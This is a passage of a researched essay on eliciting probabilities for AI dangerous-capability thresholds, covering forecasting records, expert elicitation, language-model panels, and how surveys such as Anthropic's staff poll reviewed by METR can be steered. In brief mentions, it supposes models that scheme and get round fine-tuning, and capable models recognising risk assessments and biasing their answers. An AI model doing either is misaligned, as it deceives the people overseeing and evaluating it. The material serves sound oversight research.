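Defenders of stated probabilities reply that many capability claims, unlike claims about extinction, can be checked against results. A trial can show whether novices with a model do better in a laboratory than novices without it. In August 2025, Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute that it was running such a trial. The institute then surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, according to its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They forecast the trial's results and recorded in advance how different results would change their estimates of biological risk.

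Asking experts in advance how particular results would change their estimates partly addresses the problem of claims nobody can check. The probability of a biological attack may never be checkable, but if an expert says beforehand that a certain result would double her estimate, others can hold her to that. They can also compare her answer with those of colleagues who said the same result would not change their estimates.

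True capability claims are settled more often than false ones, because proving an ability is easier than ruling one out. A well-calibrated assessor can therefore appear to underestimate danger. Suppose she gives each of 100 claims a 30% probability, and exactly 30 are true. Demonstrations confirm 15 of the true claims, and thorough trials refute 10 of the false ones. Of the 25 settled claims, 60% are true, so anyone who scores only those will conclude that her probabilities were half what they should have been, even though she was perfectly calibrated across all 100.

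Sometimes the resolution is itself a judgment, such as OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached the Critical level. Scoring a forecaster against that conclusion would measure how well she predicts OpenAI's judgments, which may differ from how well she predicts what Astra can do.

### The record so far

The 2022 tournament has produced the most useful record, although its questions concern test scores rather than dangerous capabilities. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

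| Result that occurred | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. The four low probabilities are related failures, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress in language models would have been wrong on all of them.

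Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median domain expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So participants did not consistently underrate new technology, a bias that might have been easy to correct.

Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it still did not clearly beat the trend. The current trend is therefore an anchor for questions about test scores, and the forecasters would have done well to stay close to it.

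The institute's later study of biological risk comes closer to dangerous capabilities. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities. One was matching a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which the median respondent expected only after 2030. The researchers then had the comparison made and found that models had already matched the virologists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* names OpenAI's o3 as one such model.

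An error of this kind directly affects larger estimates. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models had certain abilities, including the ability to pass the virology test. The study determined whether models could pass that test but could not show whether 1.5% was a reasonable estimate of the risk if they did.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of public forecasts, reports that predictions about 2025, made that year and in the years before, mostly overestimated advances in AI. Its author warns of a selection effect, because people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to expect rapid progress. The institute chose its participants differently, and they underestimated advances instead. Correcting for bias therefore requires knowing first who was on the panel.

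### Whether a known bias can be corrected

The arithmetic for correcting a panel's probabilities from its track record is simple. Suppose 40% of the claims to which a panel gave a 10% probability proved true. In odds, the panel said 1 to 9 when it should have said 2 to 3, which is six times higher. If the panel next gives a claim 30%, multiplying those odds by six raises the probability to 72%.

It is hard to know whether the factor of six still applies. Experts who read about their past errors may already have raised their estimates, in which case applying the factor would correct for the same error twice. The factor may also come from the wrong kind of question. Experts who underestimated how soon models would pass a virology test may overestimate how much passing it helps an attacker, and the two errors could partly cancel. The resolved AI questions concern the first kind of error and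 provide almost no evidence about the second.

The forecasts did badly on questions where a better anchor, the trend, was readily available. That is a reason to make assessors start from the trend and explain any departure from it. This record does not prove that the numbers fail, though a critic might read it that way.

The forecasters' error is no reason to think that they would have judged better without numbers. We can also see the error only because they gave figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make this point about risk estimates in general in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*: a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute than a prediction that it will rise tenfold.

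### Splitting the claim into parts

Another reply is that an assessor can divide the claim into smaller ones, some of which have better evidence. Murray and colleagues do this for cyberattacks, separating the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack. They first estimate each part for a world without AI, where incident reports and historical frequencies help, and then ask experts how much a model of a given ability would change each estimate.

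For the second stage they use a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate). A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with a model whose limit is a particular benchmark task. Such a model solves that task and easier ones more than nine times in ten, and usually fails at harder ones. The experts answer the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to an attacker's chance of success.

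Each expert first investigates and answers alone. She gives her lowest and highest plausible values, her best guess and her confidence that the true value lies within that range, a format meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers, and forecasting specialists question their reasons. Each expert makes a second, private estimate, and the analysts combine these second estimates. Murray and colleagues do this by simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws values from that expert's ranges for every part of the model and calculates the result. After many runs, the spread of results reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

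The procedure makes the judgments easier to inspect, since a reader can see which expert gave which figure and why. It is harder to say whether it makes them accurate. In one small test, Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that he was paying attention and knew the field, but the figures concerned attacks without AI, where experience is a guide, so the test provides little evidence about estimates of what AI adds.

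Splitting also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues note that an expert who judges a whole step can draw on everything she knows about such steps, while a detailed breakdown leaves out the routes its designer did not think of. Experts may also picture different routes when they answer the small questions, so that their combined answers describe no attack that could happen. Small errors also compound. If an attack has five steps, each with an estimated 70% chance of success, the estimate for the whole attack is about 17%. If the five estimates are all ten points too high or all ten points too low, the true figure is about 8% or 33%, respectively.

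Independent errors would partly cancel, but the same misjudgment of an AI model's skill is likely to affect every step. Participants in a workshop of 22 specialists raised this problem, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent. According to the workshop report, more detail may give a false sense of accuracy where data are poor. Splitting an estimate into parts helps when at least some of the parts have evidence of their own, but without that evidence the assessor is making several guesses instead of one.

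### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

IDEA, as Murray and colleagues use it, gives every expert equal influence. A method that Roger Cooke published in 1991 gives more influence to experts who do better on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst asks these alongside the questions of real interest. For every quantity, each expert gives the three values that she thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

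These values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer in the lowest band, nine in each of the middle two and one in the highest. Suppose one expert's counts are 1, 10, 8 and 1, and another's are 4, 6, 5 and 5. The second expert's ranges were too narrow, since nine of the 20 true answers fell outside them. Cooke's calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, is about 0.97 for the first expert and 0.001 for the second.

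The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that nobody gains by giving ranges wide enough to contain every answer. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. In the example, the second expert would have almost no influence, however confident she sounded.

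For dangerous capabilities, the method is only as good as its seed questions. Questions about unpublished benchmark scores and trial results would help identify who can predict test performance, but not who can tell what that performance means for an attacker. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks, so giving more weight to the more accurate participants would probably have changed the group's long-run estimates very little.

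### Panels of language models

Murray and colleagues estimate that structured elicitation for one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Developers release new AI models every few weeks, so several researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models.

Barrett and colleagues built a panel from 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance produced a probability, received a summary of the others' answers and produced a new one. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers changed less between rounds, so repeating the same answer could increase an instance's weight.

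Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All the questions had resolved, and all dated from after the model's training data ended. They report that the panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasts, even though the human forecasters had more recent information. The panel's answers were also less extreme. Good calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 40 of the 100 questions resolved yes, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone tell which events were more likely.

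Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight possible flaws in the cyber safety case. The panel gave 71% to the claim that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, for example, and 19% to the claim that models scheme and get round fine-tuning. They ran the process ten times, and the standard deviation for each flaw was between 4 and 7 percentage points.

That spread shows how repeatable the process is, not how close the answers are to the truth. All 50 instances are the same model with the same training data, so any mistake they share will appear in all ten runs. If the right figure for the first flaw were 30%, the runs would still cluster around 71%. The researchers can also change the spread without learning anything about safety, by adjusting a parameter called temperature that controls how much the model's answers vary. They found that at a setting of zero the answers became too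 similar. The "± 6%" in "71% ± 6%" is therefore not a margin of error. It is also unclear what event would show that cyber risks "may" outpace monitoring, so the 71% figure could not be scored even in principle.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested newer models against known answers much closer to the subject. They took three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid the success rate of one AI agent at a time and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other agents. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels largely lost this advantage, which suggests that they had been using relevant knowledge.

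The simulated experts estimated success rates well but were less reliable about uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is always the situation when a developer assesses its most capable model yet.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts on quantities with no known answer. In an earlier study by Murray and others, two human panels estimated how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware using models of different ability, and their answers differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel. It could hardly have agreed with both, so when experts differ this much, closeness to them is weak evidence of accuracy.

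Discussion among simulated experts can also make a panel look more certain than it should. On another set of questions, answers from the same model playing different roles differed by 2.4 points at first, but by only 0.5 after the simulated experts had read a summary of each other's answers. Answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before the exchange and 4.4 after it. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the differences between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final agreement within a panel.

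In a September 2026 workshop report, Jackson and colleagues explain why researchers keep returning to panels of language models despite these weaknesses. Few people understand both a field such as virology and how AI systems work in practice, and the workshop participants thought meaningful estimates require both kinds of knowledge. They were unsure whether superforecasters could fill the gap on technical questions, such as how much a given ability helps at one step of a cyberattack. Language models are plentiful, but using them to judge the danger of language models is circular. A panel may share the blind spots of the system it assesses, and more capable models might recognise such assessments and bias their answers.

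The report does not rule out language models, but it calls for validating them and combining them with human oversight. It also acknowledges that the usual way to validate a risk model, comparing its predictions with what happened, is unavailable for catastrophes that have not occurred. Researchers can meanwhile compare several risk models, which may disagree widely about the expected damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most.

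## The objection that the numbers can be steered

When the same evidence could lead one honest expert to say 10% and another to say 50%, whoever organises the assessment can choose between them. The organiser is often the developer, which earns money from the model and must pay for stronger safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. The objection doesn't assume that anyone is lying, because the published figure depends on the organiser's choices even when every expert answers sincerely.

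Suppose ten assessors estimate the probability that a model has crossed a biological threshold. Five biologists say 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%, and five AI researchers say 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The average is 30%. Each row of the table changes only one choice.

| Choice | What the organiser does | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Asks only the biologists | 10% |
| Wording of the threshold | Adds "without expert supervision", and every assessor halves her figure | 15% |
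| Answers on offer | Offers only "below 50%" and "50% or above" | "Seven of ten think it unlikely" |
| Follow-up questions | Goes back to the three who said 50% or more, and each comes down 20 points | 24% |
| Combination rule | Reports the median instead of the average | 25% |

An organiser could defend any of these choices. Biologists know more about laboratories, for example, and a median is less sensitive to one extreme answer. But the effects add up, and asking only the biologists with the stricter wording lowers the figure to 5%. An organiser who wanted a higher figure could have got 50% by asking only the AI researchers.

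### Sixteen members of staff

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, involved most of these choices. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked sixteen of its technical staff whether there was a greater than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

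Anthropic reports that eleven of the sixteen first said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher. The company then contacted those last five to clarify their views, and its final count was 0 of 16.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR criticised the survey's answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. If all sixteen respondents had believed 45%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, which most readers would take as a confident no.

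The follow-up was one-sided because Anthropic went back only to the five who had given worrying answers, not to the other eleven. It had a reason to question them, since several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as very low estimates of how much the model sped up their own work. Anthropic says that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had received only summaries of the conversations.

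Even without pressure, one-sided follow-up can bias a count. Suppose 40 of 100 staff believe a model could replace a junior colleague and 60 do not, and one in five on each side misreads the question and ticks the wrong answer. The first count of "yes" is 32 plus 12, or 44. If the organiser checks only those 44, the 12 who ticked "yes" by mistake switch to "no" and the count falls to 32. The eight who ticked "no" by mistake are not asked again, so their errors remain. Checking everyone would have given the true figure of 40.

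One of Anthropic's five never answered the threshold question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and stated in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In the post publishing its original review, METR (2026) said this miscounted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR wrote its updated review expecting Anthropic to make this clear.

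The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, the tier of safeguards associated with the threshold, and its opening line described the survey as "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The table containing the crucial question was labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing plausibly made reassuring answers somewhat more likely, but considered it a minor issue. The survey question was about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, and the risk report dropped that word, which made its claim slightly stronger than what the staff had said.

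METR's more serious concern was that the danger could exist before the threshold was crossed. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only set the overall direction, AI progress could speed up enormously. Staff could still truthfully answer that no model had fully replaced a researcher.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on heavy users. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, reasoning that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people without much experience of a model cannot judge it well. METR's own trials of AI's effect on programmers had made it doubt that people's answers to such surveys are well calibrated. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could judge the most it could do.

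Sixteen answers is also a small sample. Even if the sixteen respondents had been chosen at random and had all clearly answered no, up to about 17% of the staff could hold the opposite view, by the same 95% bound that applies to a run of failed tests. That bound covers only staff opinion, and the staff could all be wrong about the model.

To improve such surveys, METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended more participants, neutral wording and a description of how long each participant had used the model. The first recommendation would make the answers more precise, which makes this case harder to cite as evidence against using probabilities. Anthropic had published a count of yes/no answers, which can look reassuring because it doesn't show whether respondents put the chance at 1% or 45%.

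METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field. METR says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report. The case shows that the same survey process could have produced the same reassuring count even if staff had held much more worrying beliefs, but not that Anthropic reached a wrong conclusion or set out to steer the survey.

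### A majority rule and the next survey

Anthropic had set a rule for interpreting the staff survey for its previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarised the rule as requiring most respondents to think the model could not automate a junior researcher's job, and most to think it made them less than three times as productive. Greenblatt objected that a model could meet both conditions and still have a large chance of being above the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought the model could do the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

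Suppose a quarter of the staff put the probability at 70% and the rest put it at 20%. The average estimate is about a third, but three quarters of the staff would answer no, which satisfies the first half of the rule. Greenblatt recommended setting a lower bar, publishing the exact questions, and giving everyone surveyed at least a week or two of access. Like METR, he largely agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but would have been much less sure if he had seen only the system card.

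Anthropic set no rule in advance for Opus 4.6, saying only that it would broadly expect a model above the threshold to receive many affirmative answers across most or all of its internal domains. Before the follow-up, five of the sixteen (31%) had answered affirmatively. That share is higher than Greenblatt's quarter but would still have satisfied the old majority rule on automation.

In Anthropic's next survey, reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, one of eighteen participants thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for the previous model, but it did not hold one this time.

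The headline count of staff who thought a model could replace a junior colleague went from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, mostly because Anthropic decided not to question people again the second time. Their first answers suggest no such rise, since the count was 5 of 16 (31%) the first time and 5 of 18 (28%) the second. Leaving the first answers alone makes the count harder to steer, but it also keeps any answers from people who misunderstood the question.

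By then the survey also mattered less. The threshold in Anthropic's revised policy concerned replacing the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic said it judged Mythos Preview to be below this threshold mainly because of a qualitative assessment by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for this assessment was hard to explain to outsiders. In August, SiliconANGLE reported that the company still considered the doubling threshold unmet but was less confident than before.

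### The Space Shuttle

Engineers and managers at NASA differed much more in their estimates of one risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones.

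Feynman found a similar pattern for the main engines alone. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. NASA management, to whom the Marshall engineers reported, said 1 in 100,000. An organiser could have obtained almost any of these figures by choosing whom to ask.

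Managers had a poor basis for their figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials also said the crewed programme used "engineering judgment" rather than numerical probabilities, but that does not explain why the engineers' judgment was so different from the managers'.

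This case supports the objection, because managers did bend the number, but it also supports stating numbers. Feynman could show how implausible 1 in 100,000 was by pointing out that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the true risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of at least one loss by then would have been 0.025%. At 1 in 100, it would have been 22%. If managers had said only that the shuttle was safe, engineers could have disagreed, but nobody could have measured the disagreement as a factor of a thousand.

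But the steering was exposed only after the crew had died. Feynman compared the figures during an official investigation, with access to the engineers and their records. A stated number helps reveal steering only if someone obtains independent estimates to compare it with. Feynman could also check the official figure against thousands of rocket flights, and no comparable record exists of what attackers can do with AI models.

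### Reasons to overstate

Interested parties may have reasons to push the figure up as well as down, so readers who assume a downward bias may correct in the wrong direction. A high probability of dangerous capability implies a powerful model, which may impress customers and investors. A developer that wants stricter regulation, perhaps because it could afford to comply more easily than its rivals, might benefit from alarming figures. An outside evaluator or a biosecurity team may find it easier to raise money if the threat looks serious, and may expect more blame for missing a danger than for a false alarm. These incentives don't show that anyone has inflated a figure, but they apply to some of the independent experts who might serve as a check on developers.

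Caution can also raise a rating beyond what the evidence supports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, and that it chose the higher one out of caution. Mowshowitz thought the arguments weak and leaned towards "medium". The rating concerns overall risk rather than capability, but an assessor could also raise the stated probability of a dangerous capability out of caution.

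Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 6% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, but reports 12% to be safe. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 10%, her adjustment triggers them, and readers can't see that she made it. She could instead report 6% and recommend a trigger of 5%. The developer would still strengthen its safeguards, and readers could judge her evidence and her caution separately.

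### Whether verdicts are harder to steer

Defenders of probabilities reply that an organiser can also steer a verdict, so replacing the number with one does not remove the problem. For example, to certify the space shuttle's turbine blades for a given running time, NASA originally required two sample engines to each run twice that long without failure. It gradually relaxed this rule until the limit for one set of blades was 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had already found a crack. The American aviation regulator counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely fractured blade, and Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed under that definition.

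AI developers can also change their thresholds. In one trial, Anthropic asks experts to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help, and counts the critical failures out of a possible 18. It originally said that an average below 4.5 would be an important signal of increasing capability. For Opus 4.6, after further analysis and consultation with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model would have to help much more to reach it. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, which is above both thresholds, so the change did not affect the outcome. Readers can confirm this because Anthropic published both thresholds.

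Rewording a threshold can have a larger effect. The Mythos Preview system card acknowledges that on a very literal reading, that model and many others already give "significant help" to people developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic instead judged the model against the larger increase in capability that it had meant the threshold to describe, and said it would probably revise the policy to match. Mowshowitz writes that the version of the threshold in the August report covers only models that can substitute for scarce human expertise, and he worries that this excludes other routes to a weapon. He expects developers in general to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, but to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not.

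So verdicts are at least as easy to steer as numbers. An organiser can influence the same choices of experts, questions and follow-up, and can also move the threshold. Steering a verdict may also be harder to detect. If a panel's credence rises from 12% to 30% between two models, a developer that publishes only verdicts can report "not crossed" both times, while one that publishes the figures has to explain the increase or find a way to prevent it.

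Publishing a number gives less protection against steering when the developer has tied costly safeguards to a particular value. If five assessors give 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 30%, and the developer must act at 10%, the average of 12% triggers the safeguards but the median of 8% does not. A developer that chooses between the two rules after seeing the answers has in effect chosen whether the safeguards apply. A verdict has one advantage over a percentage here, because a named official has to take responsibility for a verdict, whereas a company can blame a percentage on its panel.

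### Safeguards against steering

The simplest protection is to fix the procedure before anyone sees the answers. The organiser writes down the wording of the threshold, the people to survey, the answer options, the conditions for a follow-up and the rule for combining the results. If she wants to resolve contradictory answers, she can decide in advance which contradictions will prompt a follow-up, and apply the same test to reassuring and worrying answers.

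A rule set in advance can still be a bad one, as Greenblatt's criticism of the majority rule shows. But if the developer publishes the rule before using it, critics can object while there is still time to change it. Developers also need some freedom to improve their tests as they learn more. They can reduce the suspicion this creates by reporting results under both the old rule and the new one. Readers could make this comparison for Anthropic's virology trial.

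Independent panels address a different weakness, since the developer no longer chooses the experts or questions them in private, but they still depend on the developer for access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review. It did not, and it made no redactions, but METR says it wants future agreements to limit companies to redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a project that began at about the same time, went further, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI giving METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's announcement, *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, reposted on the site backlist, says that the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they used AI at work. A result of 31% would have a margin of error of about five percentage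 points with a random sample of that size, whereas with sixteen people the 95% interval runs from 11% to 59%.

Outside review also requires someone to ask for it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August risk report but did not.

Developers could publish every answer with little effort. For a survey like Anthropic's, they would list each participant's percentage before and after any follow-up, with a brief reason for any change. Readers could then try other ways of combining the answers, and would notice if only the worrying ones had changed. The Opus 4.6 system card already gave the original split of eleven, three and two, so outsiders knew that five people had at first answered differently. It did not disclose that one of the five had never directly answered the threshold question,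 which METR learned only through private correspondence.

Publishing the answers also carries risks. In a group of sixteen, colleagues may be able to work out who gave which answer even without names, and staff who expect this may give safer answers. Some reasons for a high biological estimate could also help an attacker. A developer can publish all the percentages but leave out job titles and show sensitive reasons only to outside reviewers. Even with a complete list of answers, readers can't know what people left out of the survey would have said, or how the respondents would have answered a more neutral question.

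## The objection that readers mistake judgments for measurements

Publishing every assessor's answer helps only the readers who look at the list. Most people will see the combined figure elsewhere, perhaps in a news story or a table comparing companies' models. Critics expect these readers to treat the figure as a measurement, even if the assessors were honest and the developer described their work accurately.

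### How the misreading happens

Suppose a developer's table lists a success rate of 45%, an uplift ratio of 2.0 and a 30% probability that the model has crossed the biological threshold. The 30% is a judgment, but it appears in the same column and typeface as the two measurements. A hurried reader may think the model succeeds in three out of ten attempts to make a weapon, or may notice that 30 is less than 45 and feel reassured.

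A developer may publish an estimate of 30% and explain that its assessors' answers ranged from 5% to 70%, but a journalist quoting the figure in one sentence will probably leave out the range. An analyst may then compare the 30% with another company's 15% and conclude that the second company's model is safer. That would be reasonable if both figures were scores on the same test. But if the first company asked mainly AI researchers and the second asked mainly biologists, the difference may come from the choice of assessors.

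Reports published in November 2026 about METR's investigation of AI research at Anthropic contain several kinds of figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR calculated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The article also reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff using the company's most capable internal model considered themselves around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that guess, so outsiders cannot check it as they could check a calculation from published scores.

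Both articles say where their figures came from. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares the 1.9 with a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 from an Anthropic system card and Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The comparison helps show who expected what, but someone who plotted the three figures as a trend would be combining a forecast, a company's estimate and an outside evaluator's calculation.

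### Extra digits and apparent confidence

Psychologists have tested whether people trust precise figures more than round ones. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) showed participants precise answers, such as "2,611 miles", and round answers, such as "2,600 miles", to questions about quantities. Participants judged the people who gave precise answers to be more confident. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a second experiment, in which 163 paid participants guessed the prices of goods in a game modelled on a television show. They saw audience members' suggestions, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given precise figures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could exploit this preference.

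These experiments support the milder complaint about false precision, that a figure has too many digits. They suggest that a panel reporting 37.2% will seem more confident than one reporting "about a third", although the participants judged distances and prices rather than probabilities. They do not show that readers would mistake a plain 30% for a measurement.

Readers also have some reason to trust precise figures. Welsh, Navarro and Begg analysed people's estimates under uncertainty and found that those with more significant figures tended to be more accurate and came from more confident people. The number of digits also provided information that people's own confidence ratings did not. So a reader who sees 37.2% and assumes that the assessors had good evidence is following a rule that often works. The assessors mislead her if the decimal came only from averaging.

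Not all readers trust a forecaster more for being precise or confident. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* notes that precision may make a forecaster seem more credible unless people think it unwarranted. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who did well on a test of reflective thinking tended to see a very confident forecaster as incompetent, unless the situation seemed to justify the confidence. An expert reviewer and a casual newspaper reader may therefore react to the same figure in opposite ways.

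### An experiment with national security officials

American intelligence analysts have long worried that readers will mistake judgments for measurements. A 2007 National Intelligence Estimate avoided percentages because "assigning precise numerical ratings to such judgments would imply more rigor than we intend". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether percentages cause the harm this worry implies.

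The participants, 208 officials on a military education programme and 1,458 people recruited online, read invented scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Half of them, chosen at random, saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and the others saw percentages, such as 65%. All of them rated their support for the action and their support for waiting for more information on seven-point scales. A further 199 officials on another programme answered only one version of the hostage scenario.

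In two of the three groups, percentages made readers less ready to act and more inclined to wait, which is the opposite of what should happen if percentages create an illusion of rigour. Support for action fell by an average of 0.45 points among the online participants and from 5.33 to 4.52 among the 199 officials, whose support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among the 208 officials, who saw all three scenarios, support for action fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

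Some of this caution may come from the translation between words and percentages. In the hostage scenario, one group read that the mission was "unlikely" to harm civilians, and the other read that the chance was 35%. But a survey of how people understand such words, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, puts "unlikely" at 16%. The group that read percentages may have been more cautious because the mission sounded more dangerous to them.

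Caution also has a different effect when the proposed action is a safeguard. In the scenarios, a cautious official put off a raid. An executive who sees a 30% probability of a dangerous capability might put off releasing the model, but she might equally put off expensive safeguards until she has more evidence.

In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 online participants to estimate probabilities themselves, on 35 mostly factual questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half the participants answered in percentages and half chose from seven likelihood words, which the researchers converted into numbers. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap for online participants was 11%. Other ways of converting the words reduced the gaps to as little as 6% and 4%, but did not remove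 them.

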